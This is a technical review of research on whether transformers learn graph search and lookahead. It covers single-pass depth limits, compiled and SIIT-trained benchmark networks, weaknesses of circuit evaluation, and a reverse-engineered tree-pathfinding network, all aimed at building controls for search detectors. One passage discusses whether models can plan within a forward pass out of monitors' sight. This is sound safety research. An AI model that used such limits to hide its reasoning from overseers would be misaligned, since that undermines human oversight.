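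Predicting several tokens at once also helps on problems other than graphs. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of clauses, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens at once. The gain was smaller on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, where accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9%.

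In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add the task of predicting the transformer's own activations to its training. A small auxiliary network receives the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, and predicts the final activations at the next position. It has no access to the edge list, so the activations it receives must already contain whatever determines later tokens. The team prove that if this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, the activations at each position contain everything from the preceding text that matters for what follows. They report better lookahead planning than with next-token training. They use the auxiliary network only during training, so researchers would still be testing a search detector on an ordinary transformer.

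### Easier versions of the same problem

Frydenlund (2025) disputes that blocking the cheat is necessary. What matters, on this account, is having easier problems to build on, as in balanced training, and the original star task wastes the ones it contains. Several changes to the training made the task learnable for eight-layer networks:

- Hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens. With the 3 hidden in the example above, predicting 9 takes two steps back from the goal, and this is practice for the three steps that 3 requires.
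- Make the network rank all the remaining vertices of the correct arm in order, and above every vertex on the other arms.
- Name a random vertex on the arm as the goal, so that it is sometimes close to the start.
- Mix arms of different lengths in the training set.
- Train on lopsided trees, in which each fork on the way to the goal poses a small star problem, and test on stars.

Networks trained with random goals and mixed lengths learned the task even though the cheat remained fully available, which is good evidence that the cheat alone doesn't prevent learning. Another group had earlier reported failure with random goals. Frydenlund repeated the experiment under the original conditions, with a fixed training set, 100 possible vertex names and the question after the graph, and 3 of 20 runs succeeded. At that rate, a handful of runs could easily all fail.

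Frydenlund's account also makes the binary-tree result harder to interpret. In a binary tree, each choice on the path takes one fewer backward step than the one before. Switching from stars to trees therefore both removes the cheat and adds easier versions of the problem. Either change could explain why next-token training started to work, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

All of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the star graphs grew, even though the graphs tested had at most five arms and 15 vertices per arm.

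### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

The same problem occurs with general graphs. Saparov and colleagues had trained a network on the balanced distribution, which contains equal numbers of problems at every lookahead, and it was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 vertices. To test how reliably such training works, they kept the network at eight layers with a hidden size of 16 and increased the size of the graphs. For each graph size, they trained the network 14 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights. They counted a run as successful if training accuracy reached 99.5% within 236 million examples.

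As the maximum graph size increased, the share of successful runs fell to nearly zero, and the lowest test loss among the 14 runs rose at an increasing rate. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training, since the nearly perfect network was trained on 883 million examples. But given this trend, anyone who wants positive controls on larger graphs should expect to discard most of the networks they train.

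Larger networks didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they reached a plateau sooner, at a loss of around 1, but the amount of data needed to get from there to a solution showed no clear relation to network size. Networks with the one-way flow of information and position encoding common in current language models had the same difficulty. It also appeared when the team replaced the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked for the next step of a proof.

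The team also let networks write out intermediate steps in two formats. In the first, the network received the graph and the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far, and predicted the next one. Three-layer networks could learn this task at every graph size tested, but they too had more trouble as the graphs grew. With the graph size fixed at 35 vertices, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

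The second format, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one of its unvisited neighbours. Four-layer networks did well on the selection but poorly on naming the neighbour when the graph was large, and making the networks bigger didn't help either.

To name an unvisited neighbour, the network only has to find an edge that leaves the selected vertex and check that the vertex at the other end is new, which requires no planning. If this becomes hard to learn on large graphs, some of the difficulty of learning search probably comes from locating the right edges in a long shuffled list. That would fit Frydenlund's view that piecing together an arm is the hard part of the star task. It would also mean that a failure to learn on large graphs is poor evidence about lookahead specifically.

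### How many steps fit in one pass

Xu and colleagues designed the task in *The Depth Ceiling* to isolate lookahead as far as possible. They used star graphs with k arms of m edges each and asked only for the first vertex. Each network trained on a single value of m, so it couldn't learn short arms first and extend the method to longer ones, and training rewarded only a complete solution.

To compare stars with different numbers of arms, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

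skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gets a skill score of 0 and perfect performance gets 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill score of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. The team tested stars with two, three, four, five and ten arms. They credited a model with a given depth if it beat guessing for at least one of these numbers of arms, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that the result was luck.

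| Model | How the team tested it | Deepest arms it could handle (edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted with three solved examples | 7 |

The small eight-layer transformer solved stars with up to five arms perfectly when each arm had three edges, but never did better than chance when each arm had four. Using up to 32 layers, more attention heads or wider layers made no difference with four-edge arms. The network first learned to output any neighbour of the start, which gives an accuracy of 1/k when there are k neighbours. In the second stage, it either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs, which didn't help on new ones. With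 ten arms, it didn't complete the first stage.

The large models went through the same two stages but handled ten arms easily. So scale helped a lot with the number of arms and only a little with their length. GPT-4o solved a 31-vertex star with ten arms of three edges but failed on a 13-vertex star with two arms of six edges, so the size of the graph can't explain the failure.

The exact ceilings are uncertain, partly because luck in training probably affects them. Qwen3-32B learned the five-edge task with four or five arms but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned it with every number of arms except four, and there is no obvious reason why four arms should be harder than ten. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples per setting. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, because performance drops so abruptly from one depth to the next. They seem to be right for small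 networks, since Frydenlund's standard training failed on four-edge arms even with 100 million examples.

The strict test may also understate what GPT-5.4 can do. Without solved examples, it scored above chance on six-edge arms for all five numbers of arms, with skill between 0.10 and 0.23. Each score comes from only 100 problems and none passes the threshold by itself, but all five together are very unlikely to be luck. Its ability probably fades gradually beyond five edges. With three examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at five edges and 0.63 at six, and at eight it no longer beat guessing.

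### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight edges never did better than chance. Models that had learned the five-edge task did better than chance on arms of up to eight edges, without further training. These models could evidently carry out the longer computation at least some of the time, but the models trained on longer arms had not learned to do so. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between discovering a strategy during training and executing it afterwards.

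The mistakes on longer arms suggest that the strategy was to trace backward. In the earlier example, a model that traces back from 4 but stops one step too soon will answer 9 instead of 3. In 95% of its errors, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B likewise chose the wrong vertex on the right arm. Models that had failed to learn the task and were guessing didn't make such errors. The small transformer's attention patterns also suggest backward tracing.

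In another experiment, the team trained models to write down the trace from the goal back to the first vertex. The large models learned to do this in about 20 training updates, even for arms of 20 edges. The small transformer also solved most settings, including some with 20 edges. The team then removed the written steps one at a time during training, until the small transformer had to give the first vertex immediately. It then solved two-arm stars with up to six edges almost perfectly in a single pass, whereas the same architecture had failed at four edges when it had to find the strategy by itself. This is the clearest support for the distinction, although the method didn't work for four or more edges when there were more than two arms.

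The distinction explains most of the disagreement between the earlier papers. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed completely, but the shortest arms they were tested on had five vertices, and so four edges. The small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* could learn arms of only three edges, so the two results are compatible. Saparov and colleagues made discovery easier by mixing short lookaheads with long ones. Frydenlund's successful training methods also supply easier problems, and multi-token prediction may work partly for the same reason.

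A lack of easy problems doesn't explain why training becomes unreliable on larger graphs, because the networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on those graphs had plenty of easy problems to start from, and most of them still failed. Someone building positive controls should train on a mix of depths, since single-depth training rarely works beyond a few steps, but mixing depths doesn't guarantee success at every graph size.

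### What the failures leave open

These results concern small networks, or larger models that have to answer in a single forward pass, so they don't establish a limit for frontier models that reason at length. Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning for their tests, and their experiment with written traces shows how much difference intermediate steps make. The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained to write out steps were small and trained only on graph problems. Their conclusion that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training goes well beyond this evidence. They acknowledge that much larger models, training that moves from easy to hard problems, or architectures that reuse their layers might do better.

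Bachmann and Nagarajan speculated that the star-graph failure might affect story-writing, where an author has to decide on a later twist before writing the opening, but didn't test this. In an online FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan agrees that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, and that language does branch. Frydenlund warns more broadly against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, since much of the difficulty may come from features specific to these tasks.

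For search detection, the relevant limits are still those on what a model can do in a single forward pass. Xu and colleagues suggest that if models can't discover deep strategies within a pass, they will have to write down complex reasoning where monitors can read it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from training on problems of a single fixed depth. Frontier models learn from text that contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which is closer to the mixed training that allowed small networks to search much further.

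## Ways of knowing which algorithm a network runs

A pathfinding network is useful as a control only if researchers know how it finds paths. The table ranks the five main ways to learn this by how conclusive each one is.

| Source of the answer | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights written by hand or compiled from a program | The construction itself | The network looks little like a trained one |
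| Training a network to match a given program | Tests that swap activations | The match may hold only for the kind of swap used in training |
| A theorem about which weights can solve the task | A proof | It usually covers simplified networks, and may show only that suitable weights exist |
| Reverse engineering of a freely trained network | Probes, patching and inspection of the weights | The account may be incomplete or wrong |
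| Behaviour alone | Answers on chosen inputs | Different algorithms can give the same answers |

The ranking concerns certainty. Realism runs roughly the other way, so compiled networks haven't made the other sources redundant.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of the architecture. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to read from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

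Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Trace the program to get a graph of its operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an attention head or an MLP, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
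4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled network, an MLP marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for their averages.

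Researchers know what each dimension of a compiled network means, but this tidiness also makes compiled networks a poor stand-in for trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that no two variables share dimensions, whereas features in trained networks often seem to share them. They also compared the weight distributions of networks for the "x" task using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The compiled network differed from an ordinarily trained one by 6.87, while a network trained by their own method differed by 0.16. Variables are easier to probe for when each has its own dimension, so a detector tuned on compiled networks could fail on other networks.

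Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the projection used for compression. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The compiled version had a separate dimension for each place a token could move to, while the compressed version stored the place as a single number. Even after this limited training, the known program no longer described the network's computation exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar".

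### Training a network to match a program

Gupta and colleagues' method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), trains a new network to do the same computation as a compiled one, in the same places. They assign each working component of the compiled network to a component of the new one and leave some of the new network's components without a role.

Training relies on the swap used in activation patching. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 by first working out 3x. On the input x = 1 it outputs 5. If 3x takes the value it would have had on another input, x = 4, the program outputs 12 + 2 = 14. The new network should therefore also output 14 when the component assigned to 3x receives its activation from x = 4. SIIT penalises three kinds of error:

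- The network and the program give different outputs after the same swap.
- The output changes after a swap in a component with no assigned role.
- The network gives the wrong answer with no swap at all.

SIIT adds the second penalty to an earlier method. Gupta and colleagues found that without this penalty, components assigned no role computed part of the answer.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 networks. Of these, 85 implement programs from Tracr, and the other implements a simplified account of how GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence. The team used 16 of the networks to compare methods of circuit discovery, which try to find the components and connections responsible for a behaviour. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components to keep. Earlier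 comparisons on a few tasks had found the two about equal. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, did worst. A refinement of it that averages gradients along a path between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

These results may partly reflect how the team made the networks. The gradients in SIIT networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the match was perfect. The team suggests that the small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods scored poorly. SIIT also trains networks to respond cleanly to swapped activations, which probably helps any method that relies on swaps. When the team set components to zero instead, some components with no assigned role affected the output. In one network, zeroing the median component of this kind changed the answer 75% of the time. Researchers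 widely regard zeroing as unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean their circuits are "not entirely true".

A search detector has to find the right components and also judge what they compute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) comes closer to testing the second task. It uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 labelled components. A language-model agent is given the circuit and has to describe the role of each component.

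### Pathfinding in the published sets

None of the 16 tasks in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation is pathfinding. They include counting words, removing duplicates and detecting spam by keywords. The tasks added later are mostly operations on single numbers or short lists, such as taking square roots or reversing a sequence. Of these, 59 come from *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. RASP programs are hard to write, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote only 57 out of 101 correctly in the *TracrBench* tests. Search programs also normally need loops, which RASP lacks. *Loom* (2026) mentions a successor to RASP, ALTA, that adds them.

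Some theoretical papers construct pathfinding transformers by hand. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024) proves that a 17-layer transformer, applied repeatedly, can carry out breadth-first search or Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, and that 15 layers are enough for depth-first search. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives weights for several tree-search strategies. Its theoretical model leaves out layer normalisation, has each attention head select positions outright instead of weighting them, and replaces the MLP with an arbitrary function. As with compiled networks, researchers know for certain which algorithm these transformers run, but the transformers themselves are unusual.

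### A proved depth-first search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives the clearest example, a two-layer network with proofs checked by the program Lean. The prompt lists the graph's edges, the goal and the start, and the network then writes each vertex it visits, including repeat visits.

The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the token for the end of an edge also holds the vertex where the edge begins, and each visited vertex also holds the one visited before it. The second layer has two attention heads. The forward head gives a score of about c₁ to every vertex that the current vertex has an edge to, and lowers the scores of vertices already visited. The backtracking head gives a lower score, c₂, to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one. It identifies that vertex by adding up arrivals and subtracting departures, so trips to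 a child and back cancel out.

On the six-vertex graph from the first section, with start A and goal F, the scores work out as follows if the network begins with B:

| Visited so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C: c₁ | none | B |
| A, B | D: c₁ | A: c₂ | D |
| A, B, D | none | B: c₂ | B |
| A, B, D, B | none, since D is visited | A: c₂ | A |
| A, B, D, B, A | C: c₁ | none | C |
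| A, B, D, B, A, C | E: c₁ | A: c₂ | E |
| A, B, D, B, A, C, E | F: c₁ | C: c₂ | F |

Neither head uses the goal. The full written trace is a search, but within one forward pass the network only distinguishes visited from unvisited vertices. The network is therefore a negative control for methods that detect search within a forward pass.

Additional layers let the network look further ahead. In the deeper construction, the second layer stores, for each vertex at the end of an edge, the set of vertices one step away. If a layer stores the set of vertices within r steps of each vertex, the next layer can look up the sets for all the vertices in that set and combine them to get every vertex within 2r steps. The final layer checks whether the goal is in the set for any unvisited neighbour, and uses ordinary depth-first search if it isn't.

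With three layers, the radius is one. At A, the set for C contains D and E but not F, so the network defaults to B, the first neighbour in its fixed order. With four layers, the radius is two and the set for C contains F, so the network moves directly to C. The four-layer network selects moves by where they lead, so it is a positive control even under the narrow definition of search.

The same paper proves that one layer isn't enough unless it is very large, where size is the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision. On dense graphs with N vertices, one layer needs a size that grows at least as fast as N² even to find the only edge leaving a given vertex, while the two-layer network needs only about N log N. A theorem of this kind can rule out an algorithm, but it gives a rate of growth rather than an exact threshold for a particular network. It assumes correct answers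 on every graph, so a smaller network could still be right on most graphs. Theorems can also predict what training will produce, as Ye and colleagues' theorem on edge counting does.

The proof that training can produce depth-first search is a strong result, but it covers only the two-layer version, which researchers had largely built before training. The first layer is fixed, and training changes only the matrices that decide where the second layer's heads attend. The training data use a single graph shape with its vertices renamed in every possible way, and the learned rule generalises to all graphs of the same size.

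*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different construction. Its network explores a hidden tree by choosing at random among the branches it hasn't tried.

| | Two-layer network, November 2026 | Random depth-first search, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | All edges and the trace so far | The current vertex, its type and the history of moves |
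| Graphs | Any directed graph | Trees in which every vertex has either k children or none |
| How it avoids repeats | Subtracts visited vertices | Suppresses moves already tried at the current vertex |
| When it goes back | No unvisited neighbour remains | It reaches a wrong endpoint or has tried every child |
| Training signal | The correct next vertex | A reward for reaching the goal |

Yang and colleagues prove that training on trees of depth one and then depth two is enough for a network to succeed on deeper trees. After training only on depth one, the network often failed to go back from a vertex whose children it had all tried. The network can't look ahead because the tree is hidden from it, so a detector that reports lookahead inside its forward pass is wrong.

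### Reverse engineering and behaviour

Most trained pathfinding networks have no construction or proof that shows which algorithm they run, so researchers have to work it out after training. They have done this for a network that climbs trees from the goal and for one that merges sets of reachable vertices. These networks are more natural test cases, but the explanations are less certain. For example, others had used the published circuit for name completion in GPT-2 small as ground truth, but Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. They left out the first-layer MLP because the original study hadn't analysed it, although swapping its activations changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

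A network's behaviour is even weaker evidence of which algorithm it runs. Kim and colleagues trained transformers to imitate the choices of known search strategies, but a transformer can imitate a strategy closely while using different internal steps. Behaviour is more useful for ruling algorithms out. If a network fails on graphs that breadth-first search would solve within the available steps, it isn't running breadth-first search correctly.

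### The circularity problem

Researchers who reverse-engineer a network to learn which algorithm it runs usually use probes and patching, and a search detector may use the same tools. If patching is misleading in a particular network, the reverse-engineered answer and the detector's answer can be wrong in the same way, and the detector would then be scored as correct.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a practical concern. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it and measuring how close the output stays to the full model's. The paper compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to check whether the one that scored better on this test also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. For circuits that four discovery methods had found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit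 scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. This also happened when the true circuit was known. On one InterpBench task, with zeros as the replacement, the worse circuit scored better in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average.

The proposed explanation is that replacing signals from outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components being tested, so a circuit can score well because it handles unnatural inputs well. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong choice in 96 of 100 selected cases.

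Agreement between similar tests is weak evidence that they are right. Three scoring formulas all scored the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%) of circuits discovered in pretrained models. The formulas used the same patched runs, so any distortion in those runs affected all three. Geng and colleagues also used patched runs to decide which circuit was better, so their error rates aren't fully independent of the problem they measure. Matching the model's answers doesn't show that a circuit is the true mechanism either. On an InterpBench task that reverses a sequence, circuits from one discovery method matched the model 100% of the time, while the known circuit of the same size matched it 97.8% of the time.

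### Partial remedies

One remedy is to identify the algorithm by a method that the detector doesn't use. If the detector relies on patching, for example, researchers could work out the algorithm from the weights. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer discovery methods based on several principles so that users can cross-check them. They also warn that changing what replaces the removed activations can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so a second score from the same patched runs is hardly independent.

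Researchers can also use the proposed algorithm to predict the network's answers on new graphs, preferably including its mistakes, before running it. In the example, the four-layer depth-first search should go straight to C. If an extra vertex separates E from F, the goal is out of range and the network should go to B, while a rule that counts edges would still choose C. Researchers can test these predictions without access to the network's internals, but two algorithms may agree on every graph they try.

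Planting a known algorithm in a network avoids the need for reverse engineering. The deeper depth-first search could serve as the program in SIIT-style training, which would give a pathfinding control with more natural weights. But SIIT relies on swaps, so this control would be a better test for detectors that don't. Recent work also plants algorithms in full language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that compiled processors into Qwen models with billions of parameters, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) compiles exact circuits into pretrained models without any gradient training. This second method keeps the circuit in its own block, with zero weights between it and the rest of the model. A detector might pick up that separation instead of the algorithm, so a fair test would also need models whose planted circuit is separated in the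 same way but doesn't search.

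## The tree-pathfinding network: climbing from the goal to the root

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a small transformer that learned to find paths in trees without anyone building an algorithm into it. The paper explains what each layer does for goals up to five edges away. For more distant goals, the network combines the algorithm it uses for nearer goals with other mechanisms, and the explanation is incomplete.

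### The task and the network

Each problem is a random binary tree with 16 vertices, where each vertex has edges to at most two others, called its children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a vertex with no children), and finally the root. The network must write out the path from the root to the goal.

The network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it output exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. More than 10¹⁷ such trees exist, so it can't have memorised them.

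Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the published code and found two problems. The code measured accuracy per vertex instead of per path, and the tree generator left a clue to the answer, because every child off the path to the goal had a higher number than its parent. With both problems fixed, a retrained network still got 99.9% of whole paths right, and the original account of its mechanism held up. The clue mattered much more in a version of the task where the network only had to say whether the goal was reachable. Accuracy was 80–90% with the clue and 50–60% without it.

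Maltoni and Ferrara's network learned paths of up to 15 edges, even though small transformers usually fail on star graphs with four-edge arms. The easier versions of the problem in the training data probably helped, as in Frydenlund's successful experiments on stars. After one pass through the data, the network predicted the vertices near the goal much better than those near the root, and it could find only some of the shortest paths. It learned the longer ones later.

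### One level per layer

In one of Maltoni and Ferrara's example trees, the path from root 4 to goal 9 is 4→8→2→5→9. Vertex 4 also has an edge to 13, and vertex 8 has one to 11, so the network could follow a wrong edge at either vertex.

The first layer's attention head gathers the information that the later layers need. It copies the first token of each edge into the position of the second, so the position of the 9 in 5→9 holds both ends of the edge. It also copies the goal into the last position in the prompt, where the model has to output the first move.

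From the second layer on, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends at the vertex it has just reached and copies in that edge's starting vertex. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head. It is the reverse of an induction head, a well-known component that helps language models continue repeated text. If the text contains A followed by B, an induction head responds to a later A with B, while a deduction head responds to a later B with A.

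| Layer | What the head finds | Vertex it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 9 |
| 2 | The edge 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | The edge 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | The edge 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | The edge 4→8 | 4 |
| 6 | Nothing further to climb | none |

The last position now holds the whole route, and the network outputs 8, the vertex just below the root. It then runs again to choose the move from 8, which requires climbing only three edges.

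A network with L layers uses the first layer for copying, which leaves L − 1 steps of backward chaining, or five in this case. It is less clear what makes the network stop climbing. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a report on an earlier stage of the project, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) suggested that the MLPs check whether the climb has reached the right vertex. They based this on attention patterns and didn't test it.

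### When the goal is too far away

Another tree, from an appendix to Brinkmann and colleagues' paper, has root 9 and goal 11, nine edges apart:

9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11

The root's other child is 7, which leads to a long dead end. Climbing five steps from 11 reaches only 15, which isn't enough to determine whether to start with 1 or 7.

The network climbs from several vertices in parallel. To do this, it uses positions whose tokens it doesn't need, such as the commas between edges, or the first tokens of edges, which the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens, and they serve as working memory. At each one, the network copies in a vertex as a subgoal and climbs from there. In the last layers, it collects the partial routes that overlap with the one at the final position and joins them there.

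In the example, the main climb goes from 11 to 6 in the first four layers. If one register token has meanwhile climbed from 6 to 13, and another from 13 to 9, the three pieces make up the whole route. The network then has the information it needs to choose 1.

The register tokens' subgoals can't be tailored to the goal, because most of this work happens at positions before the goal in the prompt. Across 1,000 trees, each register token tended to start from the same numbered vertex. One usually started from vertex 6, wherever that vertex was in the tree, but switched to another if 6 was a leaf or hadn't appeared yet. Whether the chains connect therefore depends partly on chance. The network stores single chains at a few positions, whereas in the network that Saparov and colleagues trained on general graphs, each vertex stores the set of vertices it can reach.

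When the pieces leave a gap, the network falls back on a simple rule: prefer a child that isn't a leaf. The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry this out by attending to every edge except those that leave the current vertex. Each of these edges lowers the score of the vertex it enters and raises the score of the vertex it leaves. Vertices already on the path also have their scores lowered. The effects add up as follows:

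- A leaf elsewhere in the tree only loses.
- For other vertices elsewhere, the gains and losses roughly cancel.
- A child of the current vertex doesn't lose anything, and it gains if it has children of its own.

This rule doesn't use the goal, so it is a heuristic. It often works on long paths because they leave few vertices for side branches. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 vertices, so a wrong turn is likely to lead to a leaf. The rule doesn't help at vertex 9 in the example, because both 1 and 7 have children.

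### What the probes and swaps show

Brinkmann and colleagues tested each part of this account separately. They first trained linear probes on 8,000 examples and tested them on another 8,000. They report F1 scores, which combine the rates of false alarms and misses into one number, where 1 is perfect. After the first layer, a probe at the second token of an edge recovered the whole edge with a score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. At the first token the score was only 0.19, as expected, since information can't flow back from a later token. The score of a probe for the goal at the positions where the network writes its path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

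The probe for the partial routes in the register tokens scored about 0.93 after layer four. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the network's own attention patterns to work out which route each register token was supposed to hold, and trained the probe on those routes. The score shows that the activations contain what the attention heads seem to have moved there, but not that the network uses it.

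The strongest evidence for the climb itself comes from causal scrubbing. The hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes the vertex ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the tree with goal 9, the layer-3 head should write vertex 2. If another tree also has vertex 2 two edges above its goal, the head's output there should be an acceptable substitute, however different the trees are otherwise. The researchers made such swaps and calculated how much of the performance survived:

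L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A score of 1 means the swap left the loss unchanged, and 0 means the network did no better after the swap than the uniform model.

The score was close to 1 for goals up to five edges away. On longer paths, it stayed high for the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network predict wrong answers with high confidence. On long paths, those two heads must be doing something other than climbing, which fits the account of merging and the leaf rule.

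The choice of baseline makes middling scores easy to misread. The network has a vocabulary of 35 tokens, so L_random is ln 35, about 3.56. Suppose a network identifies the current vertex's two children but guesses between them. Its loss there is ln 2, about 0.69. If the normal loss is close to zero, this network scores about 0.8 without using any information about the goal. Redwood Research, who use a different baseline with shuffled labels, warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%. The result for short paths is so close to 1 that this criticism doesn't undermine it. But the researchers swapped one head at a time, so the test doesn't show that the whole account would hold if every permitted swap were made at once.

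Activation patching provided the missing causal evidence for the register tokens. The researchers replaced the activations at these positions after layer four with those from another tree, choosing cases with long paths and a fork at the current vertex. In ten runs of 1,000 samples each, they measured how far this shifted the network's preference between the two trees' answers. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and hardly any at five, but a significant effect beyond that. The register tokens don't fully explain the network's choices, and other influences include the leaf rule.

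In a final scrubbing test, the researchers did not alter what the register tokens and the edges' second tokens contributed to the last two layers. The network then kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This result is consistent with the full account, but the test was also easier to pass because it changed fewer activations.

Most of this evidence comes from probes and swaps, which a search detector may also use, so it is open to the circularity problem. For the first two layers, the researchers also multiplied out the weight matrices and found the expected patterns. The first head attends to the token just before the current one in each edge, and the second matches the goal to the edge that ends there. From the third layer on, the MLPs made this kind of analysis intractable. We can therefore check a swap-based detector against independent evidence only for the first step of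 the climb.

### Which prompts the explanation covers

The network trained on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed it only on lists in backward order, with the edges near the leaves first and those near the root last. They report, as a preliminary observation, that it seems to work much the same way on other orders, with minor variations such as different register tokens.

The order could matter more than that, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the edges in their tree network also seemed to climb. The position for the edge 14→10 attended to the edge 7→14, and so probably picked up the vertex above its own starting point. In later layers, it could pick up vertices further up. If the last position then reads such an edge, it may move up several levels in a single layer. This is possible only when the upper edge comes earlier in the prompt, and in backward order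 it always comes later. The published analysis therefore excludes a mechanism that the network may well use on ordinary shuffled prompts. Anyone who uses the network as a control should either list the edges in backward order or repeat the analysis for the order they use.

The original network used different tokens for a vertex depending on whether it came first or second in an edge, which might have made the edges easier to match. Maltoni and Ferrara used the same token for both positions, and the network learned the task just as well.

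### Whether climbing a tree counts as search

A solver that climbs a tree from the goal never has to choose between routes. Xu and colleagues show how many steps this saves on a star with k arms of m edges. Starting at the goal takes exactly m steps, while a solver that starts at the centre has to follow all the arms at once or try them one after another, which can take up to about k × m steps. Maltoni and Ferrara likewise regard the tree network's climb as a simple alternative to a full search such as breadth-first or depth-first.

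Sheshadri and colleagues used a broader definition. They counted any iterative procedure for choosing actions to reach a goal as search or planning, though ideally the procedure would be general enough to work for many goals. Climbing the tree from the goal to the root clearly qualifies. They acknowledged that this kind of algorithm differs greatly from the realistic planning that safety researchers care about.

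The answer also depends on the distance to the goal. When the goal is at most five edges away, the network searches in the wide sense but not the narrow one, like any solver that only climbs.

When the goal is more distant, the case that the network searches in the narrow sense is somewhat stronger. The register tokens may hold several partial routes, some of them on the wrong branch, and the network has to use the ones that connect. But it might do this without comparing them, by looking up a stored route that begins where its own climb stopped, the way it looks up an edge. Maltoni and Ferrara note that nobody fully understands how the network merges the routes, so the question is open. Where only the leaf rule decides the move, the network doesn't search in either sense.

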